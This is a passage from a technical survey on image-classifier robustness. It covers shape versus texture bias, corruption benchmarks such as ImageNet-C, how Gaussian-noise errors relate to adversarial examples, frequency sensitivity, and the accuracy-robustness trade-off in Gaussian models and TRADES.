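| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
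| Supervised vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training, with stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 retained after the 6-by-6 shuffle.

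The treatments were not equally strong, however. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, nearly the same smoothing filter removed about 48% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle removed 82% of the shape. ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy with the filter and 72% with the shuffle. If losses grew in proportion to the amount removed, shape would still matter about twice as much as texture, but nobody has established that they do. The measures also score texture as fully preserved after shuffling, although the pieces are only about 37 pixels wide and the cuts interrupt any larger pattern. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no treatment isolates a cue perfectly and that the cuts introduce artificial edges.

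Part of the dispute is over terminology. Geirhos and colleagues contrast texture with global shape, and their texture images include crowds of whole bottles, whose contours Burgert and colleagues would count as local shape. A network that detects small bottle-like contours anywhere in the image could therefore be called texture-biased in one study and reliant on local shape in the other. Both descriptions are compatible with a network that makes little use of an object's overall outline.

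Even with agreed definitions, cue-conflict and suppression tests can give different answers about the same network. Cue conflict measures which cue prevails when cues disagree, while suppression measures whether the remaining cues are enough when one is missing. Suppose a network gives a class 3 points for matching texture and 2 for matching shape, and no class without a matching cue gets more than 1 point. For an image of an ordinary cat, "cat" gets 5 points. If the texture is removed, "cat" still wins with 2, so accuracy doesn't fall. But for a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so texture wins every conflict.

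Researchers have begun to report a network's preference for shape over texture separately from its reliance on texture. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained an ordinary image network to imitate one that had learned from an event camera, which records changes in brightness and so mainly registers edges. The trained network showed a higher shape bias on cue-conflict images, and shuffling reduced its accuracy more steeply than a standard network's. Citing Burgert and colleagues, they describe the higher shape bias as a shift in preference that does not prove the network relies less on texture.

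Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Many land-cover classes, such as fields and residential areas, have a characteristic texture but no fixed outline. The architecture and basic augmentations were the same, so these differences support the view that networks learn whichever cues predict their labels.

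### Changing the order and quality of the training images

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) kept the photographs and labels but changed how the photographs looked over the course of training. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision improves over years. Lu and colleagues combined measurements of this development from birth to age 25 into a schedule for processing training images. Early images were blurred and pale, with components below a contrast threshold removed. These limits relaxed as training went on, and all test images were sharp.

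Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which contains 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. The mildest of their three selected training schedules raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.03%. A stronger one reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the strongest reached 0.90, close to the human range. Shape bias also rose in eight other architectures and in self-supervised networks. The high scores are partly due to selection, because Lu and colleagues chose the schedules after a search on a smaller dataset that compared shape bias with accuracy.

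Reduced contrast was the most important component in separate tests. The shape bias was 0.73 with contrast development, 0.41 with blur alone, 0.44 with blur and reduced colour, and 0.85 with all three. According to Lu and colleagues, the high-contrast parts of a blurred picture mainly preserve the object's overall structure, while the low-contrast parts carry more of its texture. Removing the low-contrast parts therefore makes texture a worse predictor of the label, much as repainting does.

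To test whether order matters as well as quality, they shuffled the levels of blur, contrast and colour in time, so that images no longer progressed from poor to good. Networks trained in chronological order had a markedly higher shape bias after the first 20 simulated months than those trained in shuffled order. The usefulness of features alone does not easily explain this difference, because the distribution of image quality over the whole of training was the same. In the chronological version, shape bias appeared early and stayed high as the images became clearer and texture became informative again, so what a network learns first can evidently influence which cues it uses later.

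Shape bias can rise when texture recognition gets worse, so Lu and colleagues also tested networks on pictures of natural scenes arranged to form an abstract shape. The ImageNet network trained with the strongest schedule named the shape in 36.21% of these pictures, compared with 8.71% for ordinary training and 14.32% for training on stylised images. The mildest schedule reached only 16.43%, so a large gain in shape bias can come with a much smaller gain in shape recognition.

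In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) trained a network first on line drawings of the photographs in STL-10, a dataset with ten classes, and then on the colour photographs with the same labels. It classified 73.58% of test photographs correctly, compared with 68.79% for a network trained on photographs alone. Starting with versions in the style of Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso helped less, so extra training on altered pictures probably doesn't explain the whole gain. In the reverse order, accuracy on photographs fell to 13.43% because the network lost most of what it had learned from them. Training on photographs after drawings also reduced accuracy on line drawings, where shape is almost the only cue, from 62.62% to 29.53%, though this was still well above the 16.67% of a network trained only on photographs.

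## Corruption fragility and whether the failures share a cause

Geirhos and colleagues found that training on repainted photographs made a network rely more on shape and cope better with distorted images. If reliance on texture makes networks fragile to noise and blur, and the same fragility lets adversarial perturbations succeed, a remedy for one failure should help with the others. Rajput makes a cautious version of this claim. He argues that a network can give weight to texture because texture predicts the training labels better than shape, and that corruptions then reduce accuracy because they often move images along directions that training has made predictive. He calls this mechanism "a contributing factor, not an exclusive cause".

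### Measuring errors on corrupted images

ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet's validation images, has 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Researchers may train on other distortions but are not supposed to train on these. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a network's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Its corruption error compares the total over the five severities with that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

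$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},\qquad \text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c .$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, divides a model's errors by AlexNet's to adjust for the difficulty of each corruption, since fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The result is usually multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better.

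In the first results, from 2019, VGG-19 scored 88.9, ResNet-18 84.7 and ResNet-50 76.7. Much of this progress came from higher accuracy on clean images, where AlexNet's error rate was 43.5% and ResNet-50's was 23.9%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from its error rate on corrupted images before comparing it with AlexNet. If a corruption raises AlexNet's error rate to 80% and ResNet-50's to 61%, the corruption error is 61/80, or 76 on the usual scale, but the relative score is (61 − 23.9)/(80 − 43.5), or 102. ResNet-50 still makes fewer errors than AlexNet, but its accuracy falls slightly more. The measured relative scores also changed little from AlexNet to ResNet.

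More recent networks do better. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report an mCE of 66.5 for a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network. Their own training method lowered these scores to 61.5 and 50.7. ConvNeXt-base still makes about half as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. These scores are typical of ordinary ImageNet networks and are not necessarily the best achieved.

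Small differences in the image files can change a network's measured accuracy. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a network trained with Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published files, which JPEG compression had altered slightly. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, even though people can hardly see the difference between the images.

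### How errors in noise predict the distance to an adversarial example

Ford and colleagues argue that errors in random noise and adversarial examples are largely the same phenomenon. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at an $\ell_2$ distance $d$, and let $w$ be the unit vector that points straight at it. Gaussian noise $\delta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input value causes an error when $w\cdot\delta>d$. Because $w$ has length 1, the variance of $w\cdot\delta$ is $\sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2=\sigma^2$, whatever the number of inputs. The error rate $\mu$ is therefore

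$$\mu=P(w\cdot\delta>d)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac d\sigma\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

If a model misclassifies 1% of noisy versions of an image at $\sigma=0.1$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx-2.33$ and the boundary lies at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noise vector has length $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation only about 1/24 as long as typical noise, which causes an error 1% of the time. With three inputs instead of 3,072, typical noise would have length 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. The large gap comes from the number of inputs, as it did for the weighted sums of a linear classifier.

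If the decision boundary is flat, its distance from an image grows only slowly as the error rate under Gaussian noise falls. For that distance to exceed 0.5, the $\ell_2$ budget that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, the error rate at $\sigma=0.1$ would have to fall below about three in ten million. This helps explain why Goodfellow and colleagues gained so little protection from training on random noise as large as the attack.

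To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for its nearest error. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close as the error rate in noise suggests, and an unusually shaped decision boundary is not needed to explain their distance. The search may miss closer errors, so the measured distances are upper bounds.

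The link can also be used to check claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only made gradients useless to attackers, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The same test would be useful for Haldar and colleagues' long training runs, because their CIFAR-10 result relies on a weak gradient attack.

### Where the flat-boundary formula fails

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a similar result for boundaries of any shape, but for noisy images instead of clean ones. If a share $\mu<1/2$ of the noisy versions of an image are errors, at least half of the noisy versions lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps the errors as far from the typical noisy image as possible. The clean image can be much further from the boundary than the flat-boundary formula predicts if the errors form a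 shell around it.

The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues departs from the formula in this direction. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so a network can resist small changes by applying a threshold to each pixel. With a threshold of 0.5, no change of 0.3 can turn a black pixel white, but Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$ does so for about one black pixel in twenty. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made the network better at resisting small perturbations but left it only 78.2% accurate in such noise, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. The adversarially trained network also deviated most from the line among the CIFAR-10 networks, and its decision boundaries were further away than its errors in noise predicted.

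The nearest error can also be closer to an image than the formula predicts from a single wrong class. In one example, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph as miniature poodles at $\sigma=0.08$. The formula puts the poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class succeeded at 0.189. An attack free to choose any class found an error at only 0.024, where the network labelled the image an indri, a kind of lemur.

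The derivation assumes that noise spreads equally over all directions in pixel space. Fog and reduced contrast do not, so accuracy under Gaussian noise may be a poor predictor of accuracy under either.

### Which frequencies a network depends on

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and form its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies, so it stands out at high frequencies, where natural images have little. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

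In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures with part of the frequency spectrum removed. Accuracy exceeded 30% when only the lowest frequencies remained and the pictures looked like blobs of colour. It exceeded 50% when only high frequencies remained and people could see almost nothing in the pictures. High-frequency patterns in real photographs are therefore useful features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

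Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies a trained network depends on by adding one wave at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each with an $\ell_2$ norm of 4, and recording the error rate. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones. With random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

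This explains how a network can be more robust to noise but less accurate in fog. It can learn to withstand noise by ignoring high frequencies, but it then depends more on the low frequencies that fog changes. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and average accuracy on corrupted ones over five severities. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations, from which Yin and colleagues removed changes in brightness and contrast. The mCE here uses the standard network as its baseline instead of AlexNet.

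| Test images | Standard training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average over 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

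Whether adversarial training helps with corrupted images overall depends on how the errors are averaged. It raised average accuracy but worsened the mean corruption error (mCE), which expresses the error on each corruption as a percentage of the baseline's error before averaging. Error on fog rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a corruption error of 273, while error on shot noise fell from 32.3% to 17.3%, a corruption error of 53.

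Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy in fog. It lost 14.6 points between clean and foggy images, compared with 6.3 for the standard network. The evidence on contrast is weaker, because in the table the adversarially trained network lost fewer points from its clean accuracy than the standard network did. The disadvantage was much clearer when Ford and colleagues compared the same adversarially trained network with a different standard network, which had an average contrast accuracy of 92.2%. At the highest severity, the standard network was 85.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one 55.3%.

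Yin and colleagues tested the Fourier explanation more directly by putting a filter that removed high frequencies in front of an otherwise standard network, trained without noise or attacks. Accuracy rose to 74.5% on images with shot noise and 87.7% on those with glass blur, but fell to 81.9% on those with fog and 69.2% on those with altered contrast. Restricting the network to low frequencies was therefore enough to produce the trade-off.

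However, frequency alone does not determine how training on one corruption affects accuracy on another. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at every frequency. Its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though it had become less sensitive to low-frequency waves. They suggest that networks can more easily learn to ignore high frequencies than low ones, because low frequencies carry most of a natural image. The trade-off between noise and fog is also not inevitable, since AutoAugment improved performance on both.

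Adversarial perturbations can also use lower frequencies. Those for the standard network had more high-frequency energy than natural images, but those for the adversarially trained network had a spectrum similar to natural images. An attacker can still use the remaining frequencies when a defense such as JPEG compression removes the high ones. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, also found that which frequencies a network is sensitive to depends on its dataset, training method and architecture, so the pattern for one CIFAR-10 network may not hold for other image classifiers.

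### Adversarial training raises shape bias

Texture often lies in the fine detail that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore, so such training should reduce texture bias. Zhang and Zhu (2019) reported this effect in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured it in three architectures adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.

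The shape column below gives shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures. The other columns give accuracy on altered photographs. They include only photographs that both networks in a pair classified correctly before alteration, which removes the difference in clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues made the scrambled images by cutting each photograph into a grid and rearranging the pieces.

| Network | Training | Shape bias | ImageNet-C | Scrambled | Silhouettes |
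|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Standard | 26.4% | 35.1% | 34.6% | 7.7% |
| AlexNet | Adversarial | 65.3% | 44.9% | 16.9% | 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet | Standard | 25.1% | 58.3% | 49.7% | 10.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Adversarial | 65.6% | 38.8% | 31.2% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 22.2% | 56.9% | 58.0% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 70.4% | 48.8% | 34.5% | 22.3% |

Adversarial training raised shape bias by about 40 points or more in every architecture, but it raised accuracy on corrupted images only in AlexNet, by ten points. GoogLeNet lost almost 20 points and ResNet-50 lost 8. Chen and colleagues describe the adversarially trained networks as no better than the standard ones on ImageNet-C, which overlooks AlexNet's gain. A large increase in shape bias therefore did not reliably improve accuracy on corrupted images, even with differences in clean accuracy removed.

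Adversarial training seems to raise shape bias largely by making fine texture less available to the network. In AlexNet, it made the first-layer filters much smoother, so they let through less of the pixel-to-pixel variation that noise adds. Units in the hidden layers came to detect simpler patterns, including colours and textures, rather than objects, which fits the small effect of adversarial training on the visual anagram score.

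### Raising shape bias without repainting the photographs

Repainting a photograph makes texture a poor predictor of the label, but it also exposes the network to many more visual styles. Either change could explain the corruption results of Geirhos and colleagues. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) by training ResNet-18 networks on edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of the contours in a photograph. Edge maps keep the shapes and remove the texture without adding styles. They trained the networks first on edge maps alone and then on edge maps and photographs together, all from 20 ImageNet classes.

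On 400 cue-conflict pictures, a network trained only on photographs made 63 shape decisions. A network trained with repainted photographs made 144, and one trained with edge maps made 155. Randomly changing the mean and spread of the edge-map network's internal features for photographs, which alters their apparent style, raised its count to 193. The repainting and edge-map networks were equally accurate on ordinary validation images, but only repainting considerably improved accuracy on corrupted images. Edge maps did not help consistently.

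Mummadi and colleagues then got the highest shape bias by training networks on edge maps with painting styles applied, which kept none of the original texture. They got the best corruption accuracy by blending those stylised edges with the original photographs, which brought the texture back and greatly reduced shape bias. If shape bias were what protected networks from corruptions, the same training should have produced the highest shape bias and the best corruption accuracy. They conclude that the variety of styles improves corruption accuracy and that the higher shape bias is a by-product.

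They also took a network trained on ordinary photographs and tuned only the parameters that scale and shift its normalised features. Tuning these on repainted images considerably raised shape bias, and tuning them on corrupted images considerably raised corruption accuracy. Ordinary training had evidently produced the necessary features but given them little weight.

These experiments cover one architecture and a small set of classes, and a high shape bias does not guarantee good shape recognition. Better evidence that shape helps comes from Lu and colleagues, who trained a network on images of gradually improving quality, which also improved its recognition of abstract shapes. At high severities, their network was about twice as accurate as a standard one under noise, blur and difficult weather, and three to four times as accurate for defects such as compression and missing pixels. Under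 the strongest projected gradient descent attack they used, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the standard network. Shape recognition, corruption robustness and adversarial robustness therefore improved together, as we would expect if the three failures share a cause.

The schedule is also a form of augmentation, though, because the network trains on blurred and low-contrast images. Networks that received only the blur or colour part of the schedule improved mainly on blur and compression. The contrast part, which contributed most to shape bias, also helped with most corruptions and attacks. It could have done both by teaching the network to ignore weak patterns, without shape bias itself providing any protection. Comparing the corruption accuracy of networks trained in chronological and shuffled order would come closer to isolating shape bias, since both train on the same range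 of image quality. The attack was also fairly mild. It left the standard network 11% accurate, whereas the attack used by Chen and colleagues left their standard networks below 0.4%.

### Features that stay stable under corruption

Yang and colleagues looked for the source of corruption fragility inside the network. They call a feature robust if its value changes little when a corruption changes the image, regardless of whether it predicts the label. Their measure divides the change in the feature by the change in the input:

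$$D=\frac{\|z-\hat z\|}{\|x-h(x)\|},$$

where $h(x)$ is the corrupted image and $z$ and $\hat z$ are the feature's values for the clean and corrupted versions. By this measure, unlike the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, a feature that never changes would count as perfectly robust, though it would be useless for classification.

In a ResNet-18 trained on clean images, the share of stable features fell from the early layers to the deep ones under both Gaussian noise and fog. To test whether stability matters for classification, Yang and colleagues split the first stage's units into a more stable half and a less stable half. They switched off each half in turn and used clean images to fit a new linear classifier to the network's final features. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was much smaller with only the more stable half active, and this held across 15 corruptions.

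One training method keeps the more stable units and replaces others with altered copies of the stable ones. It lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) of a basic ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 72.4, while clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. Both measures improved for VGG-19, so greater stability does not always reduce clean accuracy.

This is good evidence that unstable internal features contribute to corruption errors, but it does not establish that adversarial attacks exploit the same features. Yang and colleagues caution that findings about adversarial perturbations may not apply to corruptions such as fog, because these change the structure of the whole image. Testing for a common cause would require switching off the units most sensitive to fog and measuring whether attacks become harder.

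### Comparing failures across 48 networks

If one cause accounted for most of these failures, networks less prone to one should tend to be less prone to the others, however they were trained. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) tested 48 ResNet-50 networks trained with different methods, including augmentation, repainted images, adversarial training, contrastive learning and modern training recipes. Using a single architecture matters because differences in architecture can affect both a network's biases and its accuracy.

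They measured shape bias, reliance on low and high frequencies, and the critical band, which is the range of frequencies where added noise most disrupts recognition. They compared these with average accuracy in four groups of benchmarks:

- ordinary ImageNet photographs
- corrupted images and naturally difficult photographs
- changes of concept, such as sketches, cartoons and repainted pictures
- images altered by projected gradient descent attacks

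No bias predicted accuracy in all four groups. Networks with higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Outside the adversarially trained group, shape bias correlated significantly only with accuracy on changes of concept. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5. The table lists these correlations alongside the results of changing a network's training.

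| Pair of failures | What happens when training changes | Pattern across the 48 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples and texture bias | Adversarial training reduces both | No significant correlation outside the adversarially trained group |
| Texture bias and corruption errors | Repainting reduces both; edge maps reduce texture bias without consistent gains on corruptions | No significant correlation outside the adversarially trained group |
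| Adversarial examples and corruption errors | Adversarial training helps with noise but makes fog errors more common | Accuracy under attack does not correlate with most other benchmarks |

The frequency results were also mixed. Gavrikov and Keuper measured reliance on a frequency range by the share of clean accuracy that remained when only that range was present. Across all 48 networks, reliance on low frequencies correlated only with accuracy under attack. Reliance on high frequencies went with lower accuracy under attack but higher accuracy in the other three groups, which is surprising if high-frequency features only make networks fragile. But even the network that used high frequencies best recognised only 9% of images on average from those frequencies alone, and the gains levelled off or reversed beyond a modest reliance. A narrower critical band went with higher accuracy on ordinary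 and corrupted images but lower accuracy under attack.

Low-frequency reliance and shape bias had a correlation of 0.66, but shape bias can increase without greater low-frequency reliance. A network trained on images repainted to remove their texture had a shape bias of 0.81, compared with 0.21 for the standard network, but its low-frequency score was lower, at 0.56 compared with 0.63.

The benchmarks that correlated with each other also correlated with ordinary accuracy. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs had a correlation of 0.79 with the average of the other benchmarks, excluding repainted pictures and attacks. Some of the agreement between tests may therefore reflect general classification ability rather than a shared source of fragility. The study is also correlational, and its adversarially trained networks were unusually similar because they had nearly identical training settings.

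These results count against a single dominant cause. The close link between adversarial examples and errors in Gaussian noise does not support one either, because a nearly flat decision boundary produces the link whatever features the network uses. Rajput's weaker claim is compatible with the evidence, but correlations like these can hardly refute it, since other causes could hide the effect of a contributing factor. A stronger test would vary only how much a nuisance improves label prediction during training, and measure whether texture bias, corruption errors and adversarial vulnerability all change with it.

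## The accuracy cost of robustness in models that can be solved exactly

In a model with a few kinds of Gaussian feature, parameters set how much each feature reveals about the label, and formulas give the clean and robust accuracy. Photographs don't allow such exact control. Researchers can use such a model to work out whether a robust classifier must be less accurate even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and which assumptions force that result, but they can't use it to establish why a particular network loses accuracy.

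### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known example comes from Tsipras and colleagues. Two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, are equally likely. The first feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features equals $\eta y$ plus independent normal noise of variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

Let $d=3{,}072$ and $\eta=2/\sqrt d$, or about 0.036. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.4% of the time. The average of all of them has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, so its sign is correct with probability

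$$\Phi(\eta\sqrt d)=\Phi(2)\approx 97.7\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, about 0.072, can subtract $2\eta y$ from every weak feature. Their means change from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and the accuracy of the average falls to $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%. The same budget is far too small to reverse $x_1$, which takes a change of more than 1.

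The table compares three classifiers for $p=0.95$. The last weights each feature by the evidence it provides, which gives the highest possible clean accuracy.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the weak features shift by $2\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Strong feature only | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Best combination | 99.2% | 9.8% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier escapes this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is an error rate, not a perturbation), then its robust accuracy against a budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

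$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

The proof uses two situations that the classifier cannot distinguish. In the first, the input is unattacked, but $x_1$ is wrong by chance and the weak features point to the true class. In the second, $x_1$ is right and an attacker has reversed the weak features. An accurate classifier must follow the weak features in the first situation, so it also follows them in the second, where they point to the wrong class.

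Let $a$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs where $x_1$ is right, and $b$ its error rate on those where $x_1$ is wrong. Its overall clean error is $pa+(1-p)b$, which is at most $\delta$. After the attack, answers that were errors become correct and the two cases swap frequencies, so the accuracy is $pb+(1-p)a$. Since $p\ge 1/2$, this accuracy is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error.

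For $p=0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only $x_1$ reaches it.

More data cannot remove the trade-off, because the theorem also covers a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. But the trade-off depends on three assumptions about that distribution. The first is that $p<1$. If $p=1$, the strong feature alone is perfect with or without an attack. The second is that the weak features follow $y$ rather than $x_1$. If they followed $x_1$, they would add nothing once $x_1$ is known (the case of screening), and using $x_1$ alone would again be the best choice for both kinds of accuracy. The third is that the additional evidence is spread across many weak features. If one feature with mean $2y$ replaced the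 3,072 weak ones, it would predict the label just as well, with 97.7% accuracy, but the same attack would reduce this only to 97.3%.

In a different Gaussian model, due to Schmidt and colleagues, the only obstacle to robustness is a shortage of data. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) explain it. Each of the $d$ features has a mean of size 1 on average, with a sign that depends on the class, and noise with a standard deviation of order $d^{1/4}$. A classifier that uses a single training example as its weights can be accurate on clean inputs, because the noise in those weights mostly cancels over the $d$ features. An attacker can choose the signs of the perturbation so that the noise adds up instead. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt n$, and the classifier becomes robust to a small fixed perturbation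 budget once $n$ is of order $\sqrt d$. Robustness in this model requires more data but does not reduce accuracy in the long run, whereas in the model of Tsipras and colleagues it reduces accuracy however much data there is.

### TRADES: separating clean errors from boundary errors

An attacked input can be an error for two reasons: the classifier was already wrong about it, or it was right but the input lay too close to the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

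$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{clean}}+R_{\text{boundary}},$$

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across its boundary. In the example above, the average of the weak features has a clean error of 2.3% and a boundary error of 95.4%. The strong feature has a clean error of 5% and no boundary error.

The equation holds for any classifier on any data, so it does not imply a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a trade-off, in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true label alternates between intervals of width $\varepsilon$, the largest change an attacker can make to an input. A classifier that follows these intervals has a clean error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because every input is close enough to a boundary for an attack to succeed. A classifier that always gives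 the same answer has an error of 50% on both measures. The conflict arises because the allowed perturbations can change the true label. If gaps wider than $2\varepsilon$ separated the intervals, a classifier could place its boundaries in the middle of the gaps and make no errors of either kind.

Zhang and colleagues turned the decomposition into a training method called TRADES. For two classes, let the sign of a score $f(x)$ be the predicted class. TRADES minimises

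$$\mathbb E\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big)+\max_{x'}\ \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where $x'$ ranges over the allowed perturbed versions of $x$ and $\phi$ is a loss that falls as its argument rises, such as the hinge loss $\max(0,1-u)$. The first term is the ordinary loss and stands in for the clean error. The second compares the scores before and after the attack. If they have opposite signs, their product is negative and the hinge loss exceeds 1. The average of the second term is therefore an upper bound on the boundary error, with the advantage that gradient descent can reduce it.

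The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two kinds of error. When $\lambda$ is very large, the second term is almost constant, and in the striped example TRADES tends towards the classifier that follows the stripes. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, TRADES tends towards the constant classifier. With more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues use cross-entropy for both terms and multiply the second by $1/\lambda$. On CIFAR-10, raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 increased a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

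The second term of the TRADES loss compares the output under attack with the clean output, rather than with the correct label as in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, so it needs no labels and can also use unlabelled images. Boundary error counts only inputs that the classifier gets right, but this term covers all inputs. TRADES therefore pulls the clean and attacked outputs together even when the clean output is wrong, as *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out. A later method, MART, treats misclassified examples separately. According to *THAT* (2021), when there are many classes, those with probabilities near zero can dominate the KL divergence that TRADES uses to compare outputs, although they hardly matter for the prediction.

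### When an adversary makes a weight exactly zero

TRADES lets the user choose a compromise, but it does not specify which features the classifier will drop. Tsipras and colleagues answered this for their own model, using a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. After standard training, the classifier relies mainly on the weak features, but adversarial training with a budget of at least $2\eta$ gives every weak feature a weight of exactly zero. The threshold for a zero weight can be found using linear regression.

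Let $r=y-w\cdot x$ be the residual, the error of a linear prediction. As with any linear score, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$ can change $w\cdot x$ by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case residual is therefore $|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and adversarial training minimises

$$F(w)=\mathbb E\big[(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)^2\big].$$

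Suppose that the features and the label are Gaussian with mean zero, and write $S$ for the standard deviation of $r$. The average of $|r|$ is then $cS$, where $c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. Multiplying out the square gives

$$F(w)=S^2+2c\,\varepsilon S\|w\|_1+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_1^2 .$$

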